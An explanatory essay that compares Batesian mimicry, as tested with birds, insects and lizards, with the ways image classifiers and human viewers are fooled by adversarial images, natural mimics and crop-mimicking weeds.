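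The first predators were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge, England. They had learned to flip the lids off small dishes to find mealworms. Each lid had a printed picture of an ordinary fly if the dish held a mealworm, or a wasp if it was empty. On the first day the birds opened both kinds about equally often. By the end of three weeks, 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeding station had flies on the lids.

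Taylor and colleagues then set out boards of 49 dishes: 17 with wasps and no food, ten with the familiar fly, and 22 with new forms, all of which held food. After about ten days, the birds were opening the wasps later than every other form, even the 75% wasps. Resemblance still gave some protection, since the birds opened the 75% wasps later than the forms at 50% or below.

The analysis covers 3,071 dishes, but only three feeding stations. Ten tagged birds made more than 80 visits each, and an unknown number of untagged birds also visited. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a great tit can learn than of what birds usually do. These birds had weeks of practice with motionless prey presented side by side, and they lost only a moment when they made a mistake. Under the signal detection rule, the same birds would avoid many mimics that they could tell from wasps if a mistake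 could get them stung. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that a bird that avoids a crude mimic may lack the motive to discriminate rather than the ability.

The birds could also tell the printed insects from real ones, but they still applied what they had learned. When the team replaced half of the printed insects with dead real ones, the birds opened the printed flies first, then the real flies, and left both kinds of wasp until last.

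Crude mimics may match no defended species closely because they imitate several at once. To test this, Taylor and colleagues added a solitary wasp as another model species at three of six feeding stations. They printed some forms that were intermediate between the two wasps and others that exaggerated one wasp's differences from the other. A form halfway between the wasps can be as far from the common wasp as an exaggerated form, but only the halfway form is also close to the solitary wasp. If resembling both species helped, the birds should have left the halfway form until later. Over 5,987 presentations they did not, and protection depended only on the distance to the nearest wasp.

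However, all the birds at those stations met both wasps. An intermediate mimic might still do better where different predators have learned to avoid different species. A weed that grows among wheat one year and barley the next is in much the same position if the weeder uses a different classifier for each crop.

To find out which features mattered most, the team then varied shape, colour, pattern and size separately in the laboratory. Thirty domestic chicks learned that flies meant food and wasps did not, and then encountered 31 combinations of fly-like, intermediate and wasp-like features. The chicks pecked at everything, but they hesitated longer over wasps (a median of 1.28 seconds) than over flies (0.86 seconds). Wasp-like colour lengthened the delay most consistently. Size also seemed to matter, although the fly was only 2 millimetres longer than the wasp. Pattern and shape had weaker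 effects, so a mimic with the right colours could apparently keep a fly's outline and lose little protection. The team had excluded 12 chicks that failed the training, so the results come from the better learners.

Invertebrate predators were easier to fool than birds. The researchers dangled printed insects in front of mantises and spiders, which they had taught to fear wasps by prodding them with one on a rod. Mantises were as slow to strike at a 50% wasp as at a full one. Crab spiders seemed to treat everything from 50% upwards alike, though their results were less clear. Jumping spiders, which see colour and detail better than mantises, were not as wary of a mimic as of a full wasp until it reached 75%. The samples were small, with eight mantises, nine jumping spiders and 50 crab spiders that each had a single trial, and the people scoring the behaviour knew which insect was on the line.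 The prod was also a harsher penalty than the birds' empty dish, so part of the gap between birds and invertebrates may come from the difference in penalty rather than eyesight.

An experiment with real prey gave similar results. Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026), in *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, offered 25 Italian wall lizards live ants of an unpalatable group and edible ants that mimic them. The lizards ate 1.8 times as many edible ants as unpalatable ones. They also ate 1.9 times as many mimics when they had not just met the model species as when they had. The mimics harmed the ants they imitated, as lizards ate 1.4 times as many of the unpalatable ants where these were closer to the mimics. The evidence on whether more accurate mimicry gives better protection is mixed. Lizards ate similar numbers of good and poor mimics,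 but two months after meeting the model species they chose the poor mimic first in 83% of cases.

### Angle and time

Most judgements of how well a hoverfly imitates a wasp come from people looking at its back from above, which may not be how a predator sees it. For *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024) ran an online survey with photographs of bees, wasps, hoverflies and other flies, and received 146 responses. Each participant saw 30 photographs from one of nine angles, which combined three camera heights with a view of the back, belly or side. Participants judged whether each insect was a bee in one half of the survey and whether it was a wasp in the other, and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

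Participants were right 90% of the time at the best angle and 79% at the worst. Both were views of the back, from a middle and a low camera. The effect of the angle varied greatly between species. The honeybee mimic *Eristalis tenax* passed for a bee in 20% to 40% of answers, depending on the angle, while the angle made little difference for its close relative *Eristalis pertinax*. Only nine to 20 people saw each angle, and people are an imperfect substitute for birds, most of which see ultraviolet. Baker and colleagues also note that biologists know very little about which predators eat hoverflies, let alone from which side they approach.

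A weeder's camera usually points down from a fixed height, so selection would favour a weed that resembles wheat from above, even if a farmer kneeling beside it could recognise it at once.

The survey set no time limit, but few hunting animals have unlimited time to decide. Chittka and Osorio argue that limited time can protect a mimic even from a predator that is able to tell it from the model species. Bees, mice and people sort similar things more accurately when they take longer, because they have to accumulate enough noisy evidence before deciding. A fly that resembles a wasp might therefore escape while a bird is still deciding. A hurried bird might also do best to avoid all wasp-like insects rather than spend time checking.

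Chittka and Osorio propose testing this "safety first" policy with three kinds of prey: red and bitter, orange-red and edible, and blue and edible. A bird with plenty of time should eat both edible kinds. A bird under time pressure should take only the blue, although this halves its intake. If so, haste is another reason why a closer copy may bring no further benefit.

They had no data on birds to support this in 2007. Since then, Wang, Chittka and Ings (2018), in *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics*, have described the speed-accuracy trade-off as known from a wide range of vertebrates and invertebrates. In Pike and Burman's experiment with electric shocks, people who risked a shock took longest to attack the patterns closest to the model species. The chicks hesitated in a similar way, taking 0.4 seconds longer over a wasp, and Taylor and colleagues think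 that such a delay could decide whether real prey gets away. These experiments did not test whether hesitation helps prey escape, because neither the patterns nor the printed insects could flee.

Time also limits what a predator learns. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* tested four explanations for poor mimicry in Australian ant mimics and found support for only one, that predators work with incomplete information. A predator has to feed while it is learning, so it may never become good at spotting poor mimics. The great tits show what happens when predators have weeks to practise.

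An ordinary network can't spend longer on a doubtful seedling than on an obvious one, because it does the same amount of arithmetic on both. The machine's speed across the field limits the time available for each decision. Driving more slowly would help only if the software used the extra photographs.

### Images built to fool networks, shown to people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images designed to fool neural networks also fool people. Nobody can read the weights out of a brain, so this has to be a transfer attack. The researchers gave each of ten networks an extra layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze, then designed each image against all ten at once. For the main test, they kept only images that fooled all ten.

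Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white noise, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. In the main test, the attack changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could see this change on the screen, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original object, so viewers with unlimited time are the reference against which the brief viewers count as deceived.

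Any disturbance makes a picture harder to read, so more mistakes on altered pictures would prove little. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also added each change upside down, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. When they counted each kind of choice separately, viewers did worse with the real attack than with the upside-down version in 61 of 91 cases, where an ineffective attack would give about half. In a further test, neither answer was correct. For example, a viewer might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". For this test, the researchers allowed changes of up to 40 steps and kept images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks. People chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, which loss of quality alone can't explain.

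The effect was still much smaller in people than in networks. Two networks not used to build the attack classified only 6% to 17% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 85% to 95% when the change was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same comparison, people's error rate rose by four to nine percentage points. This later study from Google and Google DeepMind has exactly as many viewers in each group as the 2018 experiment, so the figure probably comes from the same sessions rather than a replication. Veerabadran and colleagues also had 50 people sort cats and dogs without a time limit. They made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the attack and 8.9% with the control, so part of the original effect may have come from changes that covered up useful parts of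 the picture.

Their main experiments avoided both the short exposure and the large changes. Two nearly identical versions of one photograph stayed on the screen until the viewer chose between them. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered to make networks label it "cat" and the other to make them label it "truck". The experimenters asked viewers which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Neither answer conflicts with what the viewer sees, so even a faint influence from the alterations could affect the choice.

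Three experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 people, all found a bias in the attacker's direction. Across changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps, people made the choice the attacker intended an average of three to seven percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the smallest change, people in the cat-and-truck experiment made that choice on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to build the attack.

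A simple correction for guessing helps to interpret these figures. If viewers follow the altered signal on a share s of trials and otherwise guess, with a probability c of hitting the attacker's class by luck, they will choose it on a share p = s + (1 − s)c of all trials. Rearranging gives

s = (p − c) / (1 − c).

For p = 52% and c = 50%, s is 4%, compared with 71% for the network. A bias this small shows up only in a large experiment, because it takes about 2,500 independent choices for two percentage points to equal two standard errors.

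The viewers were mostly unaware of being influenced. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When Veerabadran and colleagues simply asked what an altered picture showed, people made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

A person can fail to notice that a picture has been altered and still name the object in it correctly, while a network gets it wrong. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who were looking for altered pictures identified only 42% of them at 16 steps and 27.4% at eight.

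### Shared perception or educated guesses

Some psychologists have claimed a closer match between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate how a network will label even images designed to fool it. Many of their images were fooling examples, which contain no object a person could recognise. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 such images, and Zhou and Firestone counted about 90% of participants as agreeing with the network more often than chance.

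Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and showed that weak agreement is enough to produce that figure. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one image in 48 on average. The original count included everyone with two or more matches and half of those with exactly one, so 45% of people guessing at random would also be counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of images, and none of the 335 matched it on half or more.

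This is still five times the chance rate, so Dujmović and colleagues looked for its source. A few images showed the thing named, such as a chain-link fence. Others shared a colour or a curve with it. For example, a network labelled a bright orange curve "volcano", and people could reach the same answer by ruling out labels for things that aren't orange. When the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, they could no longer do this. Across ten images, agreement fell from 49.8% with randomly chosen alternatives to 28.5% with similar-looking ones; guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

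The team also made images that looked like television static, and people's choices among these were no better than chance. Their choices were also no better than chance for images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, when the alternatives looked similar. Two networks would agree on the label for such an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person would agree only about 10% of the time. Transfer between networks is therefore a poor guide to transfer to people. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the 2018 experiment found a real effect on hurried viewers, but stress that it was small.

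*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) complicates the view that people are nearly immune to adversarial images. The researchers designed changes to pictures using networks trained to resist attacks, which made the networks rely less on faint details. Viewers saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest change in the main tests, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect. Exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave much the same outcome, so haste does not explain the result. The researchers could also steer viewers towards a particular animal chosen in advance.

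The table applies the correction for guessing to these experiments. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the pictures and tasks differed.

| Experiment | Expected from guessing | People who chose the network's or attacker's class | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, change of 2 steps | 50% | 52% | 4% |
| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 8% |
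| Dujmović and colleagues, random alternatives | 25% | 49.8% | 33% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, similar alternatives | 25% | 28.5% | 5% |
| Gaziv and colleagues, chosen animal | 11% | 60% | 55% |

Only the result in the last row comes close to what attacks do to networks, and it took much larger changes. The limit that Gaziv and colleagues set would, if spread evenly over the picture, allow every pixel value to shift by about 20 brightness steps, ten times the smallest change in the table. The resulting pictures also contain visible traces of the new animal. The attack could be described as deceiving the viewer or as partly painting a different animal, a difficulty that Elsayed and colleagues had raised about their own images. Either way, this is closer to mimicry than to an attack with faint noise, because the altered picture has come to look like what it imitates.

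Appearance can deceive animals and people, but small biases in forced choices differ from a network's confident error. Someone who struggles to choose between two versions of an omelette image still sees an omelette in both. For attacks designed on ordinary networks, the judgment of a person with time to look is therefore still a sound reference.

There is less reason for confidence with a wheat-like weed, because selection has to act on large features, which people also use. The great tit experiments suggest that with practice a viewer can still distinguish a very good mimic from what it imitates, but the birds received a mealworm when they were right. People who label seedlings get no such feedback unless somebody grows the plants until the species is obvious.

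## Image classifiers tested on natural mimics

Hoverflies visit the same flowers as the bees and wasps they imitate, so ecologists who count pollinators with cameras also test their classifiers on mimics. These resemblances evolved to deceive birds and other predators rather than neural networks. If a network is fooled anyway, it probably relies on some of the same features as the predators. Such a test measures how well existing mimicry fools a classifier, but not how well mimicry could fool one if it were selected to do so.

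### Honeybees labelled as flies

For *Successes and limitations of pretrained YOLO detectors applied to unseen time-lapse images*, Ștefan, Stark and colleagues (2025) mounted smartphones 15 to 20 centimetres above flowers in and around Leipzig and Halle, Germany. Each phone took a picture about every 1.6 seconds for an hour. People looked through all 460,056 pictures, drew a box around every insect or spider and recorded its group. After the team cropped the pictures to the flowers, 23,899 remained, showing 1,281 individual animals.

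Most of the training photographs for the detector, YOLOv5-small, came from citizen-science websites, where people upload their best shots and crop them around the animal. The animal's box filled 34% of a training picture on average, but only 7.5% of a field picture. The detector had eight possible labels, one of which covered both bees and wasps. A typical visitor appeared in seven frames, and the researchers gave it the label with the highest confidence in any frame, so one confident mistake could outweigh six correct but less confident labels.

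| True group | Individuals | Labelled bee or wasp | Labelled fly | Labelled another group | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees and wasps | 1,013 | 815 | 86 | 23 | 89 |
| Flies | 145 | 11 | 97 | 9 | 28 |
| Other insects and spiders | 123 | 8 | 2 | 59 | 54 |

An ecologist relying on these labels would have counted 185 flies where there were 145, and 86 of the 185 would have been bees or wasps.

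Half of those 86 were honeybees. The detector mislabelled 46 of the honeybees it found, 43 of them as flies. It also mislabelled 26 red-tailed bumblebees, 23 of them as flies. Both kinds of bee have hoverfly mimics. The 43 honeybees were about as large and sharp in their pictures as the correctly labelled ones, and the detector was about as confident in its labels. For bees and wasps that hoverflies don't imitate, it was more confident when it was right. Ștefan and colleagues conclude that mimicry most likely made the confusion worse.

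A hoverfly in nature benefits from the opposite mistake, when a bird takes it for a bee. The detector labelled only 11 flies "bee or wasp". Six of them were hoverflies, and its confidence was lower for these than for the hoverflies it classified correctly. The clearest errors were therefore misclassifications of the mimicked species. This is consistent with signal detection theory, in which overlap between two species produces errors in both directions.

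### Rival explanations for the bee errors

Among the animals it found, the detector labelled 9.3% of bees and wasps as flies and 9.4% of flies as bees or wasps. Bees and wasps outnumbered flies seven to one at these flowers, so these nearly equal rates put most of the errors on bees and wasps. The error counts are therefore poor evidence that the detector mistakes one group for the other more readily than the reverse. The rate for hoverflies alone could be higher, because the 145 flies also include species that are not mimics.

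The proportions in the training pictures may have mattered too. The detector was trained on 1,981 pictures of flies and 2,041 of bees and wasps, which gave it little bias towards "bee" when a picture was ambiguous. If it scored such a picture as 60% fly and 40% bee, and those scores were accurate for an equal mix of the two, the same picture would show a fly only 18% of the time when there were seven bees to every fly. A programmer could correct for this without making the network better at telling the insects apart. Resemblance would still explain why the picture was ambiguous, but the training proportions would explain why the detector chose "fly".

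Even without mimicry, a blurred bee looks more like a fly than like a spider or a butterfly. The researchers' statistical test ignored this and compared the 43 out of 46 with 50%, which assumes that a detector that mislabels a bee is as likely to choose "fly" as all the other groups combined. The bees and wasps that hoverflies don't imitate provide a better baseline. The detector mislabelled 24 of those and called 16 of them, or 67%, flies. The honeybees' 93% is clearly higher, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in 1,000. For the red-tailed bumblebees, at 88%, chance would produce the gap about six times in 100. Both calculations treat the insects as independent, but many of them visited the same flower in the same hour and light, so the real uncertainty is greater.

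The detector labelled 13% of the 572 honeybees, red-tailed bumblebees and sweat bees as flies, compared with under 3% of the other 441 bees and wasps. Honeybees were common, but their abundance does not explain the pattern either.

The remaining possible explanation is distribution shift. *YOLO object detection models can locate and classify broad groups* (Stark, Ştefan and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier test in which a similar small detector labelled 55 of 1,061 hoverfly pictures, about 5%, as bees or wasps. Those pictures came from the same kind of source as its training pictures, so mimicry seldom caused errors in a network of this size when the photographs were good. In the field pictures, the insects were smaller, some were half hidden by petals, and the camera was fixed above the flower. Poor pictures can easily explain a general rise in errors, but they explain less well why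 the network labelled honeybees of ordinary size and sharpness as flies with ordinary confidence. Viewing angle might explain this, since it strongly affected how often people mistook one hoverfly for a honeybee in the survey by Baker and colleagues.

The claim about confidence also rests on few animals. The difference was not significant with 43 misclassified honeybees, but a sample that small could miss a real difference, and six hoverflies are too few to support a conclusion about the mimics.

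Training on field pictures would help to separate these explanations, because it should largely remove errors that come from unfamiliar pictures. Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026) came close to this experiment in *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*. They trained and tested a network on video frames from the same type of trap, which films insects as they pass through a net in grassland. The network still labelled 334 of 6,000 hoverfly images (5.6%) as wasps and 92 of 1,018 wasp images (9.0%) as hoverflies.

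Hoverflies' share of the errors can also be compared with their share of the images, which is fairer than comparing it with an even split between wrong labels. The reported precision and recall imply that the network wrongly labelled about 436 images as wasps. Hoverflies supplied 334 of these, although they made up only 16% of the non-wasp images at that level of the classification. A hoverfly image was thus more than ten times as likely as an image of another non-wasp insect to be mislabelled as a wasp, which is hard to explain without the resemblance between hoverflies and wasps.

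The weakness here is that one animal sitting in the trap can supply thousands of images. All 3,060 training images for one family of flies came from a single individual, and the 92 mislabelled wasp images might show only a few wasps. Ștefan and colleagues avoided this problem by counting individuals, but their numbers were much smaller.

### Moths with owl eyes

*Automeris* moths of the Americas cover their hindwings at rest. When disturbed, they reveal two large ringed spots that look to people like owl eyes. Biologists disagree about whether small predators mistake the spots for eyes or recoil from any bold pattern. In *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species*, Skojec, Godfrey and colleagues (2026) used image classifiers to address the question, reasoning that the classifiers should confuse the moths with owls if the spots mimic owl eyes.

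The team took photographs from the citizen-science website iNaturalist, cut out the moths' wings and the owls' faces, and trained networks to choose between "moth" and "owl". The networks had 4, 16 or 32 filters, the small grids of weights that slide across a picture. Three of the six designs also had an extra layer of four units before the output, and the team trained each design ten times. They report that the most complex networks labelled 60% of *Automeris* images as owls. On the imperial moth, a control species without eyespots, the networks' median accuracy was 87.5%.

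With only two answers, however, random guessing would label 50% of the moths as owls. A network that gets 60% of them wrong has not learned to tell the two classes apart. The mean error, which the researchers defined to include owls labelled as moths, was 58%, so swapping the two labels would have made the networks more accurate. Even a perfect resemblance should only reduce a network to guessing, so worse results suggest a problem with the training or a difference between the training and test pictures.

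The study's regression table shows how much the result depends on the design. The regression predicts the log-odds that a network labels a moth as an owl, and log-odds of s correspond to a share of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). For 32 filters, no extra layer and training without imperial moths, the coefficients add up to

0.262 + 0.046 − 0.216 + 0.316 = 0.408,

which gives the reported 60%. Adding the extra layer brings in four more coefficients that together come to −0.360. The log-odds fall to 0.048 and the share to 51%. The same arithmetic gives the other designs:

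| Filters | Extra layer | Moths labelled owl, trained without imperial moths | Moths labelled owl, trained with imperial moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 51% | 57% |
| 16 | no | 57% | 58% |
| 32 | no | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | yes | 57% | 45% |
| 16 | yes | 54% | 51% |
| 32 | yes | 51% | 54% |

In the networks trained without imperial moths, adding filters increased the confusion of eyespots with owl eyes when there was no extra layer, but reduced it when there was one. The design with the most filters and the extra layer did about as well as chance. Skojec and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer helped here, but argue that the networks kept confusing eyespots with owl eyes as they became more complex.

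None of these networks was complex by ordinary standards. AlexNet (2012) has 96 filters in its first layer alone. Finding out whether the moths can deceive a capable classifier would require testing one, and it might well separate wings from faces almost perfectly.

The control is also limited because an imperial moth is mostly yellow, so a network could separate it from an owl by colour. A closer control would be the same *Automeris* wing with its spots painted over or replaced by squares of equal contrast. The networks also had to answer either "moth" or "owl", so their errors cannot show whether a spot resembled an eye or only a bold circle.

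Two other results are more suggestive. Heat maps of the image regions that made the networks uncertain highlighted the moths' rings and central glint, and the owls' eyes. The researchers also used separate software to measure the visual distance between pictures of different species. Moths looked slightly more like the owls whose ranges overlapped with theirs. The correlation between range overlap and visual distance was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, is too low because each species appears in many moth-and-owl pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

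### Training on the lookalikes

A network trained on both the mimic and the model species often does well. *Heliconius* butterflies of different species share warning patterns, and biologists call this Müllerian mimicry because all of the species are defended. *Deep learning on butterfly phenotypes tests evolution's oldest mathematical model* (2019) describes a network trained on sets of three photographs, two of the same subspecies and one of another. The network then identified the subspecies correctly in 86% of test photographs, compared with 5% expected by chance. This figure doesn't show how many of the errors were between butterflies that mimic each other.

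General image collections may lack the examples needed to test classifiers on mimics. No existing set of photographs combined monarch butterflies with the species that people mistake for them, so *MonarchNet* (2022) presents one. It includes the viceroy, a Müllerian mimic.

The effect of adding lookalikes to the training images is easiest to see in a detector for the yellow-legged hornet, an Asian species that preys on honeybees and is spreading through Europe. In the UK, only about six in 10,000 public reports of the hornet have been correct. Earlier automatic systems also raised false alarms over other hornets and sometimes over honeybees. In *VespAI*, O'Shea-Wheller, Corbett and colleagues (2024) placed a camera above a plain board with bait and trained two versions of a detector. One learned almost entirely from pictures of hornets, while the other also had 598 pictures of other visitors,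 many of them similar-looking wasps.

The researchers tested both versions on pictures from a later year, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct (precision) with the share of hornets found (recall). At their best thresholds, the first version scored 0.989 and the second 0.996. At low thresholds, where a detector reacts to weak evidence, the first fell below 0.95 and the second stayed at 0.99 or above. The extra wasp pictures mainly made the detector less dependent on a well-chosen threshold.

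In 55 field trials on the island of Jersey, at least 99% of the prototype's detections were correct, and with the best camera it found at least 96% of the hornets. But precision depends on how common the hornets are, and the team chose sites that both yellow-legged and European hornets visited. Where the invasive yellow-legged hornet has barely arrived, it might make up only one visitor in 1,000. If the detector found 96% of these hornets and wrongly reacted to 1% of other visitors, the upper limit that O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues report for false positives, fewer than one alert in ten would be real. The system sends a picture with each alert so that a person can check it.

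These wasps and hornets are close relatives with similar warning colours, so shared descent and mimicry may both contribute to the likeness. Among lady beetles, shared descent alone may explain it. *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* (2023) includes a picture in which a classifier correctly identifies the Mexican bean beetle, a crop pest that resembles useful lady beetles. This chosen example shows that a network can tell them apart, but not how often it fails.

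### Lookalikes that are not mimics

Some of the most dangerous confusions involve poisonous mushrooms. There is little reason to think mimicry causes them, because a poisonous mushroom gains nothing obvious from being mistaken for food.

In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tested three phone apps on photographs of 78 specimens that had reached a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia. The apps identified poisonous mushrooms 30% to 44% of the time, according to a summary by the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology. Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports a test of 12 newer tools with more than 100 photographs, in which the best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten.

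Antigifcentrum's *EAPCCT 2022 identification of mushrooms* (2022), a study from the Belgian poison centre, suggests that an app can't protect its users just by declining to answer when it is unsure. Only 18 of 63 attempts to identify toxic mushrooms gave a result the centre classed as reliable. Nine of the 18 were right, and eight named a non-toxic or edible species. Harmless mushrooms led to 33 results classed as reliable, and only one of these named a toxic species. With only 18 cases, the true rate of dangerous errors could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%, and even 20% is far too high for someone deciding what to eat.

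A narrower task gives much better results. *A Comparative Analysis of CNN Architectures, Fusion Strategies, and Explainable AI* reports 89.35% accuracy for the best single network on seven similar-looking species of inky cap. That network only had to choose among those seven species, while a forager may photograph any mushroom in the wood, including species the app was never trained on.

The rule for spraying weeds also applies here, but the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes is much larger. If eating a poisonous mushroom is 10,000 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the forager should eat only when the probability that it is edible exceeds 99.99%. An app that shows only the most likely name leaves out that probability. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, advises against using these apps to judge edibility and cites a similar warning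 from ANSES, the French food safety agency.

Some harmless snakes that resemble venomous ones are true mimics, but the available test of snake apps provides little evidence about them. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms* tested several apps on 24 photographs. One app named only two snakes correctly, so it has more basic problems than mimicry. It found no snake in five pictures, wrongly labelled ten snakes as non-venomous, and chose the wrong venomous species for seven.

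### Natural adversarial examples

Networks misclassify some pictures that contain neither a mimic nor an obvious lookalike. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 of them for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021). They started with unaltered photographs from 200 classes and kept those that ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, misclassified. In one, a network classified a dragonfly as a manhole cover. Another standard network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% of the collection correctly.

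Despite the name, these pictures aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, because nobody designed what they show. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because one network misclassified them, so similar networks could be expected to score very low. The collection showed that such networks shared many blind spots and often relied on background, colour or texture where a person would look at the object.

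It is out of date as a measure of what classifiers can do now. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, reached 77% in 2021, and Google's CoCa reached 90% in 2022, both without training on the benchmark's own classes. Blind spots specific to one generation of networks can disappear with the next, but a hoverfly's resemblance to a honeybee is a property of the animal, so it will still appear in the pictures given to later networks. A better network may nevertheless find differences that an earlier one missed.

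The gains also reach the field slowly. Ștefan and colleagues chose a detector with about seven million weights because a camera above a flower has to run on little power. CLIP's largest image encoder has about 300 million. A large network could still re-examine stored pictures overnight, which would work for counting pollinators but not for guiding a weeding machine.

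## Selection by weeding: plants that come to resemble crops

A hoverfly may fool a camera, but its disguise evolved because it fooled predators. Weeds are different because the person or machine that removes them also determines which ones leave seed. Farmers have unintentionally selected weeds this way for thousands of years, and some weeds now look remarkably like crops.

### Barnyardgrass in the rice paddies

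Most barnyardgrass sprawls along the ground and has red stems. The form that mimics rice grows upright and has green stems, so its seedlings are hard to pick out in a paddy. In *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the plant's genetics, attributes the likeness to weeding. Asian farmers traditionally planted and weeded rice by hand and pulled up whatever stood out, so over hundreds of generations the plants that looked most like rice left the most seed.

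Longjiang Fan of Zhejiang University led the 2019 study that supplied the genetic evidence, *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*. Fan reports growing more than 800 samples of barnyardgrass from across China in one experimental paddy, with three plantings of each, and repeating the test a year later with about 250 of them. A plant's posture also depends on light, water and crowding, but these are similar for plants in the same field, so differences that persist there are probably inherited.

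The team then compared the genomes of mimics and ordinary plants from the Yangtze basin. The mimics descend from the ordinary plants and split off as recently as 1,000 years ago. They also went through a bottleneck, a period in which few plants contributed to later generations. The stretches of DNA with signs of selection contain 87 genes that probably affect the plant's architecture, including LAZY1, which controls how far the side shoots lean away from the vertical.

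The genomes are better evidence that selection favoured upright growth than that weeding was the cause. The date is consistent with weeding, since farmers may well have weeded harder under the Song dynasty, when the population was growing fast, demand for rice was rising, and a quick-maturing variety called Champa rice allowed two harvests a year. But an upright plant might also compete better for light among upright rice. The United States provides a rough check on this alternative. Common barnyardgrass is a major weed there, yet the mimic never became widespread in the rice fields of the southern Mississippi valley, where upright growth should help just as much in competing for light. Olsen suspects that the mimic has no advantage there because American growers use machines instead of weeding by hand, but makes clear that this is speculation. Another explanation may be that few mimic seeds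 ever arrived.

The disguise may also limit where the plants can grow, since those that have adapted to paddies do badly in places with a dry season. Fan asks whether barnyardgrass is now losing its resemblance to rice in fields where herbicides have replaced hand weeding. If it is, that would be strong evidence that hand weeding had maintained the resemblance.

### Seeds that fooled a sorting device

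Weed seeds can also travel with the harvested grain, which was often sorted with a device. Winnowing uses moving air to separate seeds from lighter material, and sieves separate them by size and shape. A weed seed that behaves like a crop seed during sorting gets sown with the crop the next year. The American crop scientist Jack Harlan thought this kind of mimicry might be more common than the kind that fools a farmer's eye.

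Common vetch, a weed of lentil fields, normally has rounded seeds, but some vetch plants have flat ones that look like lentils. Followers of Trofim Lysenko, who suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union, claimed that lentils had turned into these plants. Breeding experiments refuted this claim. The flat-seeded plants could not breed with lentils, but they crossed with round-seeded vetch, and the second generation had about three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one. A difference in a single gene produces this ratio, so one mutation may have been enough to get vetch through the sorter.

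False flax resembles cultivated flax in appearance, seed size and time to maturity, according to *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*. A plant with all three traits can escape notice during spring weeding, ripen in time for the harvest and remain mixed with the flax seed afterwards.

Rye went furthest of these weeds and became a crop itself. It began as a weed of wheat and barley in southwestern Asia, where farmers weeding it out had to avoid pulling up much wheat by mistake. Under the signal detection rule, a large loss from destroying the crop protects even rough mimics, and early rye probably benefited from this. Harvesting then favoured rye plants that held on to their seeds until the farmer cut them. Rye became a crop as farmers carried wheat and barley into colder regions with poorer soils, where it outgrew them.

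Weed scientists often call the dupe the "operator", which can be a person, an animal or a machine. Some would include herbicides, arguing that a resistant weed resembles the crop biochemically. That definition makes almost any adaptation to farming a form of mimicry, including the ability to withstand mowing, so it does little to identify weeds that have changed their appearance. The sieve is a more useful precedent for a camera. It cannot see or learn, but it sorts seeds by their form, and that was enough to change the form of the weeds.

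### How weeding machines choose their targets

Mechanised farming may have ended selection for rice mimics in the United States because ploughs and crop-dusters treat every plant alike. Camera-guided weeding again sorts plants individually by appearance.

The oldest automatic spot sprayers use sensors instead of cameras to compare the red and near-infrared light coming from the ground (Coleman, Bender and colleagues, 2022, *Weed detection to weed recognition*). The ratio shows that a living plant is present, but not its species or exact position in the sensor's view. This is good enough in a fallow field, where every green plant is a weed. Farmers have sprayed large fallow fields this way since the 1990s, and the method is now widespread in Australia. It shouldn't select for crop mimicry, because a ryegrass plant that looks like wheat is still green and gets sprayed.

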